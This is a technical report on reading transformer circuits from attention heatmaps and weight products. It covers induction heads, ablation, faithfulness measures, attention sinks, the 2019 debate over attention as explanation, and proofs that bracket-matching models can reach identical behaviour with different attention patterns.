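# Reading learned circuits from attention heatmaps and block-sparse weights

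## Attention heads, weight products and circuits

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, by letting each position draw information from other positions. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Training sets their weights, often billions of numbers, and nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover that procedure by examining the trained network's internals.

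Researchers often start by plotting where one part of the network attends on some text, or by plotting a weight matrix. They see a clean stripe in an otherwise pale square and propose a mechanism. If the matrix is close to zero outside a few regions, they may set the rest to zero and study the small model that remains. Judging whether the small model explains the large one requires knowing exactly what was plotted.

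### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a vector called the token embedding. Many models add a second vector, the position embedding, which depends only on the token's place in the sequence. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A normalising function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

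Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers read from it through a linear projection and add their results back in, so the vector at one position can hold its token, its position, and information that earlier layers copied from other positions. Multi-step mechanisms depend on the vector's ability to hold all of these at once.

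Attention layers move information between positions, while feed-forward layers (MLPs) transform each position separately. Elhage and colleagues worked mainly with models that had no feed-forward layers, because researchers can't simply multiply weights through the nonlinear function inside them. This is a large omission, since feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

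### One attention head

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs together. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream, a column vector, at position $i$. Throughout, **$i$ is the query position**, the one that receives information, and **$j$ is the key position**, the one that supplies it. A head has four weight matrices: query $W_Q$, key $W_K$, value $W_V$ and output $W_O$. It computes a score for each pair of positions, converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, and uses the weights to mix what it copies:

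$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,W_O W_V x_j .$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the head's query and key vectors, and $j\le i$ means that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The head adds $o_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. The formulas omit bias terms and layer normalisation, a rescaling applied to the vector before each layer. Most of that rescaling can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but one factor varies with the input.

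The weights $a_{ij}$ for a fixed $i$ sum to one and form the attention pattern at that position. If a position can attend to three keys with scores 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Scores of 12, 10 and 10 give the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores in a row. Softmax also never returns an exact zero for a position the head can attend to, so "the head ignores this token" means that the weight is small.

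### Why researchers read products of weights

The query and key matrices enter the score only as a pair, and so do the value and output matrices in the copying step. Multiplying each pair out gives two square matrices:

$$W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K,\qquad W_{OV}=W_O W_V .$$

The key-query matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where an attention head attends, since $s_{ij}=x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j/\sqrt{d_h}$. Its rows correspond to the query side and its columns to the key side. The output-value matrix determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents the same two products with row vectors, which changes only the order of multiplication.

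The four separate matrices are poor things to read because the model's behaviour does not fix them. Double a head's query weights, halve its key weights, and every score stays where it was. A short proof in *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) covers the general case. In the notation used here, take any invertible matrix $P$, replace $W_Q$ by $PW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $P^{-\top}W_K$, and the product is unchanged:

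$$(PW_Q)^\top (P^{-\top}W_K)=W_Q^\top P^\top P^{-\top}W_K=W_Q^\top W_K .$$

A stripe in a picture of $W_Q$ alone could therefore vanish under a change that has no effect on any output.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows that this freedom can change which attention heads are pruned. Kim wrote one sentiment classifier in two forms that gave identical predictions and differed only in how paired weights shared their scale. In each form, Kim ranked the heads by the size of their gradients, the rates at which the model's error changes with its weights, and deleted 22 heads according to the ranking. The two sets of deleted heads differed in four heads. One pruned model kept 94.84% accuracy, while the other fell to 50.92%, about chance on a two-way task. The sizes of the individual query and key weights are just as arbitrary as the gradients Kim measured.

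Some architectures complicate the remedy. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The rotation comes between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$, so the product changes with the distance between query and key, and no single key-query matrix fully describes how they interact. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys, and Kim notes that rescaling then applies to the group as a whole. The reasons for reading value and output weights as a product still hold under both designs.

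Even the product's rows and columns have no obvious meaning, because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Rotating them, along with every matrix that touches them, would not change what the model computes. Researchers therefore multiply the product by the embeddings. If $W_E$ holds the token embeddings as columns and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, then $W_E^\top W_{QK}W_E$ gives a score for every pair of query token and key token, and $W_U W_{OV}W_E$ gives the effect of attending to each token on the logit of every possible next token. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses these two matrices. Position embeddings can replace token embeddings on either side, which divides the full matrix into blocks such as token-to-token and position-to-position. In some small trained models, nearly all the weight is in a few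 of these blocks.

### Attention heatmaps and weight heatmaps

An attention heatmap plots the numbers $a_{ij}$ for one head on one input, with query positions down the side and key positions along the top. The plot changes with the input. Elhage and colleagues say their own plots, which show attention on a single well-known passage, cannot give high confidence about how a head behaves in general. They then ran the same heads on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about which words follow which don't help.

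A weight heatmap plots a matrix such as $W_E^\top W_{QK}W_E$ and belongs to the model. No input is involved. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, call their set of weight heatmaps a complete description of the model's behaviour, on the grounds that the matrices determine scores and outputs for any possible input. For their model, which has two attention layers with one head each, 32 tokens and 32 positions, the claim is fair. (Their key-query pictures put the key side on the rows, so they need transposing before a comparison with the convention used here.)

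Reading circuits from heatmaps of weight products is hard to extend to models with large vocabularies and several layers. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one token-to-token matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. From the second layer on, heads read the output of earlier heads as well as the embeddings, so the number of products to inspect grows quickly. Brightness in a key-query heatmap is comparable only within a row, because softmax cancels any amount added equally to all of a query token's scores. A weight heatmap also doesn't show how often a pair of tokens occurs, so a bright cell may represent a pair that never appears in the model's input.

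### An induction head, step by step

The induction head is the standard example of a mechanism that researchers have read from both attention heatmaps and pictures of the weights. Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer models without feed-forward layers. Given a sequence A B … A, it finds the earlier A and copies the token that followed, so it predicts B. This works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

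The first A is at position 1, B is at position 2 and the final A is at position $n$. At the start, the residual stream at position 2 contains B and nothing about A, so the last position has no information that identifies B as the token to predict. A single attention layer cannot solve this problem.

A previous-token head in layer 1 operates at every position. At position 2, its query depends on the position embedding and best matches the key at position 1. The head reads the token A there and writes a copy into the residual stream at position 2, in different directions from those that hold B. Position 2 now carries both its own token and the previous one.

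In layer 2, the head at position $n$ forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the copies that layer 1 wrote. Position 2 holds a copy of A, so it gets a high score and most of the attention. The head then uses its output-value matrix to read the token B at position 2 and write it to position $n$, where the unembedding matrix turns it into a higher logit for B.

| Stage | Residual stream at position 2 | Residual stream at position $n$ |
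|---|---|---|
| Embedding | token B, position 2 | token A, position $n$ |
| After layer 1 | the above, plus a copy of A from position 1 | the above, plus a copy of the token just before it |
| After layer 2 | nothing further that the prediction needs | the above, plus a copy of B from position 2 |

The algebra shows where to look in the weights. If $t_A$ is the embedding of A and superscripts number the layers, the part of the layer-2 score that matters is

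$$\frac{t_A^\top\,W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\,t_A}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

Here, the key-query matrix of the second head acts on the output of the first, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. For the mechanism to work on every token, $W_E^\top W_{QK}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}W_E$ must have large entries on its diagonal, where the query token and the copied token are the same. The layer-1 matrix between position embeddings needs large entries just below the diagonal, where the key is one position before the query. Copying requires a strong diagonal in $W_U W_{OV}^{(2)}W_E$. Each of these three patterns appears as a line in a heatmap of its matrix.

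At least one other mechanism produces the same result. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report evidence of it in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The first head, at position $n$, attends to the earlier A and copies that token's *position*. The second head shifts the position forward by one and attends to the token there. The second-layer attention heatmap has the same bright cell in row $n$, column 2 under both mechanisms, although the information reaches the second head by a different route. Because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with feed-forward layers, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. Both mechanisms fit this definition, which requires the head to attend to the token that came after the earlier match and to raise that token's logit.

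### Circuits, ablation and pruning

The previous-token head, the second-layer head and the connection between them make up a circuit, which is a set of model parts and connections proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a circuit more strictly as a small directed subgraph of internal variables whose values suffice, under specified interventions, to reproduce the behaviour. The interventions must be specified because a circuit cannot run without something standing in for the rest of the network.

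Ablation tests how a part of a model affects its behavior. The experimenter replaces the part's output or weight with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with the value it takes on another input, and observes what changes. The choice of replacement can change the conclusion. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads across their smaller models. When they removed induction heads from small attention-only models, the models lost almost all of their ability to predict later tokens better than earlier ones.

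In interpretability research, pruning means using ablation to search for a small set of parts that still performs the task when the rest are ablated. Ferrando and colleagues describe an automated method that removes the network's connections one after another. Researchers can also apply the idea by hand, building a minimal model that keeps the proposed mechanism and holds everything else at zero.

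Extracted circuits are usually judged by their faithfulness, a word with two meanings in the literature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. From here on, this report uses "faithfulness" for the second, stricter meaning and "output agreement" for the first. Most published scores measure output agreement.

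Even measures of output agreement can rank circuits differently. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four automated methods on two measures: how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's, and what share of the full model's answers the circuit reproduced on new prompts. Across four language-model tasks, the circuit with the closer probabilities reproduced fewer answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Some disagreement is expected, since a tiny shift in probability can flip a close answer. Still, a researcher who selects circuits by probability alone may choose the one that reproduces fewer of the model's answers.

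### Present, sufficient, used

Someone who points to three lines in three weight heatmaps and says "this model has an induction head" might mean any of three things, each requiring different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the structure is **present**, meaning that the weights contain a previous-token pattern, a matching pattern and a copying pattern that fit together. A researcher can settle this by inspecting the weights, without running the model on any text, provided they read the weight products in meaningful coordinates.

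A stronger claim is that the structure is **sufficient** for the behaviour, meaning that a reduced model with everything but the three patterns ablated still completes A B … A with B. Whether the structure is sufficient depends on the set of inputs, what replaces the ablated parts and the standard of success.

The strongest claim is that the model **uses** the structure to produce the behaviour, meaning that the intact network, with all its other parts running, produces B through this structure. For example, if the claim is true, overwriting the copy of A at position 2 in the intact network with a copy of another token C should stop a final A from attending to that position and make a final C attend to it.

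The second claim does not establish the third, because a model can have redundant mechanisms. For example, a model could contain both versions of the induction mechanism, the one that copies the previous token and the one that copies a position. If deleting either one leaves the other still producing B, each is sufficient, but neither deletion shows how much the intact model relies on each. It could rely almost wholly on one. Redundancy can also hide a part that the model does use. Olsson and colleagues warn that when two heads do similar things, removing one may understate its importance.

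"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades its evidence that induction heads account for most of the improvement in later predictions. It rates the evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models. For large models, where it has no ablations, it rates the evidence as medium and correlational, even though heads with the same attention behaviour appear at every model size above one layer.

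## What attention heatmaps show about a mechanism

An attention heatmap is usually the first picture a researcher makes of a head, because it takes one run of the model and no algebra. Labels such as "previous-token head" and "induction head" mostly begin as names for shapes in these heatmaps.

### Stripes and the scores behind them

A previous-token head puts most of each row's weight one cell to the left of the main diagonal, so on almost any text its heatmap has a stripe running just below the full length of that diagonal.

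An induction head produces its stripe only where text repeats, so researchers run the model on repeated random tokens. Suppose the same 50 random tokens appear twice in a row. The token at position 60 first appeared at position 10, and position 11 holds the token that followed it. An induction head therefore attends from position 60 to position 11, from 61 to 12, and so on. This makes a stripe parallel to the diagonal and 49 columns to its left, starting in the second copy because the first has nothing to match. A head that attends to the earlier copy of the *current* token has its stripe 50 columns to the left. The two heads have different functions, but their stripes are only one column apart, which is very hard to see by eye in a heatmap 100 cells wide.

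Scores get around this by averaging exactly the cells that the label predicts. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the previous-token score is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}a_{i,i-1}.$$

The prefix-matching score, which identifies candidate induction heads, is the average share of attention that goes to tokens that directly followed the current token in earlier copies:

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\ \sum_{j\le i,\ t_{j-1}=t_i}a_{ij},$$

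where $R$ is the set of positions in the second and later copies. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, computed it for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 1,024 attention heads, on 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. There is no natural cut-off in that range, and a head that scores 0.3 spends most of its attention on something else.

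The score measures behaviour on an artificial input. Crosbie and Shutova call it a proxy and note that only a mechanistic check can establish that a head is a true induction head. Olsson and colleagues made such a check in small attention-only models, where the score correlated well with a weight-based measure of how strongly a head's key-query matrix matches a token with the copies that previous-token heads have written. When computing the score, they put a start-of-sequence token before the random tokens, because some heads that match prefixes on real text score unusually low without it.

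Entropy measures how concentrated a row is. Its exponential,

$$N_i=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}\Bigr),$$

is an effective number of positions attended to. A row with equal weight on three positions gives 3, while weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 give about 1.9. Some researchers post-train models to make attention sparse, which leaves far fewer cells to read. A low number says nothing about location, however. A perfect previous-token head and a head fixed on the first token of the text both have an effective number of 1.

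### How much of a head its stripe accounts for

Even a head with a high score may do useful work outside its stripe. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, measured how much in a comment printed with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood had trained two-layer attention-only transformers and found both kinds of head in them. The researchers replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version of its pattern, left the rest of the model alone, and compared the loss (the average prediction error) with the loss after ablating the head:

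$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{idealised}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

For the previous-token head, attention to only the preceding position recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, the idealised pattern of attention to the first token of the text and to exact A B … A matches recovered about 65%. Redwood's induction heads also matched longer stretches, completing A B C … A B with C, and adding those matches recovered a further 10%.

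The stripe therefore shows almost completely where the previous-token head needs to attend. For the induction head, the stripe alone accounts for only about two thirds of how much the head's attention reduces the loss. A refinement that few people would find by looking raises this to about three quarters. The rest may come from faint cells spread across the heatmap, such as weak matches between similar tokens, which are almost invisible on a colour scale set by the stripe.

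The 99% figure is an average over text, so gains on some tokens could hide losses on others. The test also kept the head's own output-value matrix, so it checked where the head attends but not what it copies.

Crosbie and Shutova instead removed the stripe and kept the rest of the attention pattern. In one of their tasks, Llama-3-8B received ten labelled examples and had to classify whether four letters followed the form X H X H. The intact model was right 91.3% of the time. They then took the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about ten heads, and replaced their outputs with average values. This full ablation cut accuracy to 59.7%. Blocking only those heads' attention to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one cut it to 65.3%, while ablating randomly chosen heads in the same layers left it at 85.9%. The induction pattern accounts for roughly four fifths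 of the damage on this task. On a task with pairs of word categories, blocking the pattern in 3% of heads lowered accuracy by 17.2 points, and fully ablating those heads lowered it by 30.0. These shares are approximate because softmax shifts the blocked weight to other positions, so the head copies information from tokens that would normally receive little attention.

### Why attention weight is not influence

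A head adds $\sum_j a_{ij}W_{OV}x_j$ to the residual stream, but the heatmap shows only the attention weights $a_{ij}$. Suppose a head puts weight 0.9 on a token whose value vector $W_{OV}x_j$ has length 0.1, and weight 0.1 on another whose value vector has length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second contributes one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, more than five times as long, even though its cell in the heatmap looks almost blank.

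Direction matters as well as length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define a token's contribution as the share of the head's output $o_i$ that it supplies along the output's own direction. With $v_j=W_{OV}x_j$,

$$c_{ij}=a_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i,v_j).$$

The contributions in a row sum to one, like attention weights, but they can be negative. If the two vectors in the example point the same way, the output has length 0.59 and the contributions are about 0.15 and 0.85. If they point in opposite directions, the output has length 0.41 and the contributions are about −0.22 and 1.22, so the token with 90% of the attention shortens the output.

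The lengths of value vectors do vary in trained models, though less widely for ordinary words. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured these vectors in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a typical head, the lengths varied by about 22% around their average. For ordinary tokens, length had almost no relation to attention weight (a rank correlation of −0.06). For the separator token that BERT places at the end of each passage, the correlation was −0.69, so large weights tended to fall on short vectors, which largely offset them. Common words also had shorter vectors but did not receive less attention, so an attention heatmap can't show this difference.

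Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether the correction matters in larger models. They ranked tokens by different measures, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted text. If a ranking is good, predictions should get much worse when the top tokens are zeroed and only slightly worse when the bottom ones are. Ranking by raw attention weight worked worst. Multiplying the weight by vector length improved the ranking, and also accounting for the vector's direction gave the best results for every model and removal rate.

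### Attention sinks

The most common real case of high weight with low contribution is the attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention but adds little to the output. In large language models it is usually the first token of the text, so it appears in a heatmap as a bright column down the left edge. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measures how common sinks are by the proportion of heads in which the first token receives at least 30% of the attention.

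Softmax gives a reason to expect them. A head's weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, so the head needs somewhere harmless to put them. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives the short derivation. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert o_i\rVert\le\sum_j a_{ij}\lVert v_j\rVert ,$$

so a head that puts nearly all its weight on tokens with very short value vectors has a very short output. The residual stream passes through almost unchanged, and the head has in effect switched itself off for that position. The results from BERT's separator token fit this account.

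Cunningham and Muça Cirone think it is incomplete. In Llama-3.1-8B they find that the value vectors of sink tokens point against those of other tokens, and they argue that sinks actively suppress information that would otherwise build up from many weak weights. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) also treats sinks as useful to the model, and reports that context length and depth influence them. Under either account, a bright first column is poor evidence that the head is collecting information from the first token. The column still matters, because a weight of 0.9 there leaves only 0.1 for all the other tokens and so reduces their contribution. Cropping the first column and rescaling the colours will produce a vivid pattern even when the head is barely active.

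### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating how far to trust attention weights before most of this work on value vectors was done. They mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a running state. A single attention layer took a weighted average of the states, and a classifier used that average to make a decision. Many papers highlighted the words with the most attention and presented them as the reason for the decision.

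Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output with respect to the word and the change in output when the word is left out. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 means that both rank the words in the same order. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation was only about 0.1.

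Next they kept the rest of the trained model fixed and changed its attention weights. Shuffling them at random often barely moved the prediction, even when the model had originally put most of its attention on a few words. For each text, they also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was the same. However, changing the weights did change the prediction when a few words were decisive, as in the records of diabetic patients.

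In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention ranks the inputs to the attention layer itself by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision flipped. Removing the top-weighted item usually changed the output more than removing a random one, so the weights were informative. But in their main models, removing the top-weighted item did not change the decision for at least 84% of test documents on every dataset. When they removed items one after another until the decision flipped, ranking by gradient often required fewer removals than ranking by attention. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, cases where the gradient ranking required fewer removals outnumbered cases where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

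Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. Alternative weights found separately for each text need not be ones that any trained model would produce. They are also easy to find, because a binary classifier reduces the text to one number. An average film review in Wiegreffe and Pinter's data has 179 tokens, so keeping the output fixed and the weights summing to one imposes two linear equations on 179 weights, which leaves 177 independent ways to vary them.

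Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of whether attention explains a model's predictions. First, they forced the classifier to use uniform attention. On some datasets this barely reduced performance (on news topics, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.960 instead of 0.964), so those tasks could not be used to decide the question. Second, they retrained the model with eight random seeds to measure how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. Third, they trained an adversary, a complete model optimized to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. Finally, they used each model's attention weights as fixed weights in a simpler classifier that processed each word separately. If the weights carry information about which words matter, the simpler classifier should perform well with them.

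| Source of the fixed weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentence sentiment | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The numbers are F1 scores. On three of the four tasks, the adversary's weights were far worse guides than the original's, so the original weights were not arbitrary. But on film reviews, one adversary matched the original's F1 score with clearly different attention, though it was less extreme than the alternatives Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should worry anyone who wants attention to give a single faithful explanation, but held that attention can still provide an explanation, even if it isn't the only one.

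Both sides were largely right, but about different claims. Trained attention contains information about which words matter, but a model could make the same predictions with different attention. The second point is the bigger problem for reading circuits from heatmaps. It also has stronger support now than these experiments gave it, because there are proofs that transformers on bracket languages can behave the same way with many different attention patterns.

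The 2019 numbers do not transfer to transformers, which have many heads in many layers, but transformers do share one of the causes, which is that the encoder mixes information between words before attention is applied. Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed much more closely with gradients, at about 0.65 on film reviews, when the encoder processed each word separately. Serrano and Smith found that attention ranked items about as well as gradients when nothing mixed the words beforehand. In a transformer, this mixing has already happened by the second layer. A heatmap's column label gives the token that was originally at that position, but the head may be reading something that an earlier layer copied there, as an induction head does.

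Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention weights as explanations are incorrect. They compute a reduced "efficient attention" that keeps only the effective components, and report that it gives minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for the model's output on tasks that need context. Their defense applies to this processed version of the attention matrix, which a plain heatmap doesn't show.

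*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a number theory transformer whose input is a list of coefficients indexed by whole numbers, with the coefficients at primes of special interest. The heads attend most to primes, particularly 11 and 13. Activation patching, a form of ablation that substitutes values from another input, also found that primes matter, but it ranked 31 first and left 11 outside the top ten. In one head, the attention on 31 was below 0.01. The patching effect can pass through any head, so the contrast is somewhat weaker than it looks. Still, the heatmaps correctly showed that primes matter but not which primes matter most. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that need to be tested by ablation or a similar method.

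### Reading patterns at scale

A model with a thousand heads produces a thousand heatmaps for every input, far more than anyone can look at. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a masked autoencoder, a vision model that reconstructs a picture from half of it. They used 72 million attention maps, each covering 256 tokens, from StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. A few tokens take most of the attention, which makes an ordinary heatmap hard for people to read. It also made the autoencoder reconstruct the hidden parts badly until the researchers put the weights on a logarithmic scale.

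The trained network turns each map into a list of numbers, which Katzy and colleagues used to group similar maps for each head. They found the familiar diagonals and vertical lines, and nested squares they had not seen described before. The squares disappeared when the input was random tokens. One group had a diagonal structure that they say resembles an induction head. This label is based only on appearance, and the prefix-matching score was designed to replace such labels.

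They then tested whether the patterns predict correct completions. For each of ten code-completion tasks, a classifier predicted whether StarCoder2's next token was correct, using only the group that each head's pattern fell into. Half the cases were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier reached 55% to 60% on tasks such as completing names and text strings, and just over 70% on end-of-line prediction with the largest model. Attention patterns therefore carry some information about errors, but not much on most tasks.

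In the last experiment, Katzy and colleagues set to zero the output of the heads whose patterns weighed most in the classifier's judgement. The best result was a net gain of 271 correct answers in 2,000, or 13.6%, on the end-of-line task. Removing too many heads, from about 100 to 400 depending on the task and model, made every answer wrong. Removing heads at random caused a gradual decline instead, so the method finds heads that matter.

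Whether a head's attention pattern accompanies right or wrong answers does not reveal what the head does. Removing a small number of heads improved accuracy whether the classifier associated their patterns with wrong answers or with right ones. If a pattern that accompanies right answers meant that the head helped produce them, removing those heads should have lowered accuracy. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete within the model and that a small removal resolves the competition, but they did not test this, and they describe their method as identifying patterns without explaining them.

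## Proofs and experiments in which one behaviour has many attention patterns

The 2019 experiments altered the attention of trained models one text at a time. A proof can cover every model of a given design if the task is simple enough to define exactly. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies balanced brackets, a task for which earlier researchers had described a particular attention pattern.

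### Brackets and the pattern a person would expect

A Dyck language is the set of strings whose brackets are properly nested. With round and curly brackets, `( { } )` belongs to the language but `( { ) }` does not. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Wen and colleagues cap the depth at a fixed limit, following Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), who point out in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that clauses in natural sentences rarely nest more than three deep.

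The model reads the start of a string and predicts the next bracket. Below the depth limit, an opening bracket of any type may come next. The only closing bracket that may come next is the partner of the most recent bracket still open, if there is one. After `( { }`, for example, that is `)`. A programmer would track the open brackets with a stack, a list that gains an entry at each opening bracket and loses its last entry at each closing one. An attention pattern that matched this method would put nearly all the weight in each closing bracket's row on the last bracket still open.

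Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found this stack-like pattern in the second layer of trained two-layer transformers. To pass their test, a model needed at least one of that layer's four heads to give its highest weight to the correct bracket. Models whose input began with a start symbol passed at every string length used in training. Models without the symbol almost never passed when there were two bracket types, yet they predicted strings of 40 to 50 brackets almost perfectly. The paper therefore already included accurate models without the pattern, although it emphasises the models that had it.

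Yao and colleagues then proved that two layers are enough. In their construction, the first layer attends to all earlier tokens to compute the depth, and the second uses the depth to find the last bracket that is still open. They also built a deeper network that matches the innermost pairs first and works outwards. A person could read either algorithm from its attention patterns.

### The balance condition

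Wen and colleagues asked what all perfect two-layer models must have in common. Their argument starts from the fact that inserting a complete pair such as `{ }` earlier in the string must not change the prediction.

Suppose the last token is a closing bracket $q$ that leaves at least one bracket open. Let $s(q,t)$ be the second layer's score between $q$ and a token $t$, and let $v_t$ be the value vector of $t$ with its mean subtracted. Layer normalisation rescales the attention output to length one, so the softmax denominator drops out and only the sum of the terms $e^{s(q,t)}v_t$ matters. A matched pair, with opening bracket $o$ and closing bracket $c$, adds this vector to the sum:

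$$u=e^{s(q,o)}v_o+e^{s(q,c)}v_c .$$

If $w$ is the contribution of the rest of the string, the normalised output after $\beta$ insertions of the pair is

$$\frac{w+\beta u}{\lVert w+\beta u\rVert}.$$

Unless $u$ is zero, this approaches $u/\lVert u\rVert$ as $\beta$ grows, and the information in $w$ disappears. But $w$ holds the only record of which bracket is still open. The prefixes `( { }` and `{ { }` end in the same token at the same depth and need different closing brackets, so a model that has lost $w$ must get one of them wrong. A model that is right at every length therefore has $u=0$. The two terms must have equal lengths and opposite directions, which gives

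$$s(q,o)-s(q,c)=\ln\frac{\lVert v_c\rVert}{\lVert v_o\rVert}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $q$. Every closing bracket must therefore score the opening member of a pair above or below the closing member by the same margin. Let $e(t)$ be the vector that the first layer produces for token $t$. For any two such closing brackets $q_1$ and $q_2$ and any matched pair, the balance condition is

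$$\bigl(e(q_1)-e(q_2)\bigr)^\top W_{QK}\,\bigl(e(o)-e(c)\bigr)=0 .$$

This ties the score of each closing bracket to the score of its partner and leaves the scores of the opening brackets free. If every combination of type and depth has its own coordinate, a designer can choose the opening brackets' scores at will and produce a huge range of heatmaps.

### A model that attends evenly to everything

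The extreme case is a second layer whose query and key weights are all zero. Every score is then zero, the balance condition holds trivially, and each row of the heatmap is flat. The model can still solve the task because the value vectors do the work. Each combination of bracket type and depth gets its own direction, and a closing bracket contributes the negative of its partner's vector. For the prefix `( { } ( )`, with $r$ for round, $c$ for curly and a subscript for depth, the contributions are:

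| Token | start | `(` | `{` | `}` | `(` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | $0$ | $+r_1$ | $+c_2$ | $-c_2$ | $+r_2$ | $-r_2$ |

They add up to $r_1$, which represents one open round bracket at depth 1. If several brackets are open, several vectors remain, and the feed-forward network uses the current depth to pick the deepest.

The first layer can also find the depth by attending evenly. It averages +1 for every opening bracket and −1 for every closing one, and the start symbol's share of the average gives the number of tokens. Without a start symbol, a prefix and the same prefix written twice would have the same average.

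Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these fitted the bracket distribution with more than 99% accuracy. A less constrained model can also learn a similar method. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a model that represents nesting depth by averaging a feature over the context. The flat heatmap correctly shows where such a head attends, but it gives no information about brackets, depth or matching.

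### What the proof assumes

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The model has two layers, and its first layer is "minimal", meaning that its output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there.
- Layer normalisation acts on the attention output before the model adds the residual stream back, and it always rescales to length one, however short the vector.
- The model makes the best possible predictions at every length, and no token has a value vector that vanishes once its mean is subtracted.
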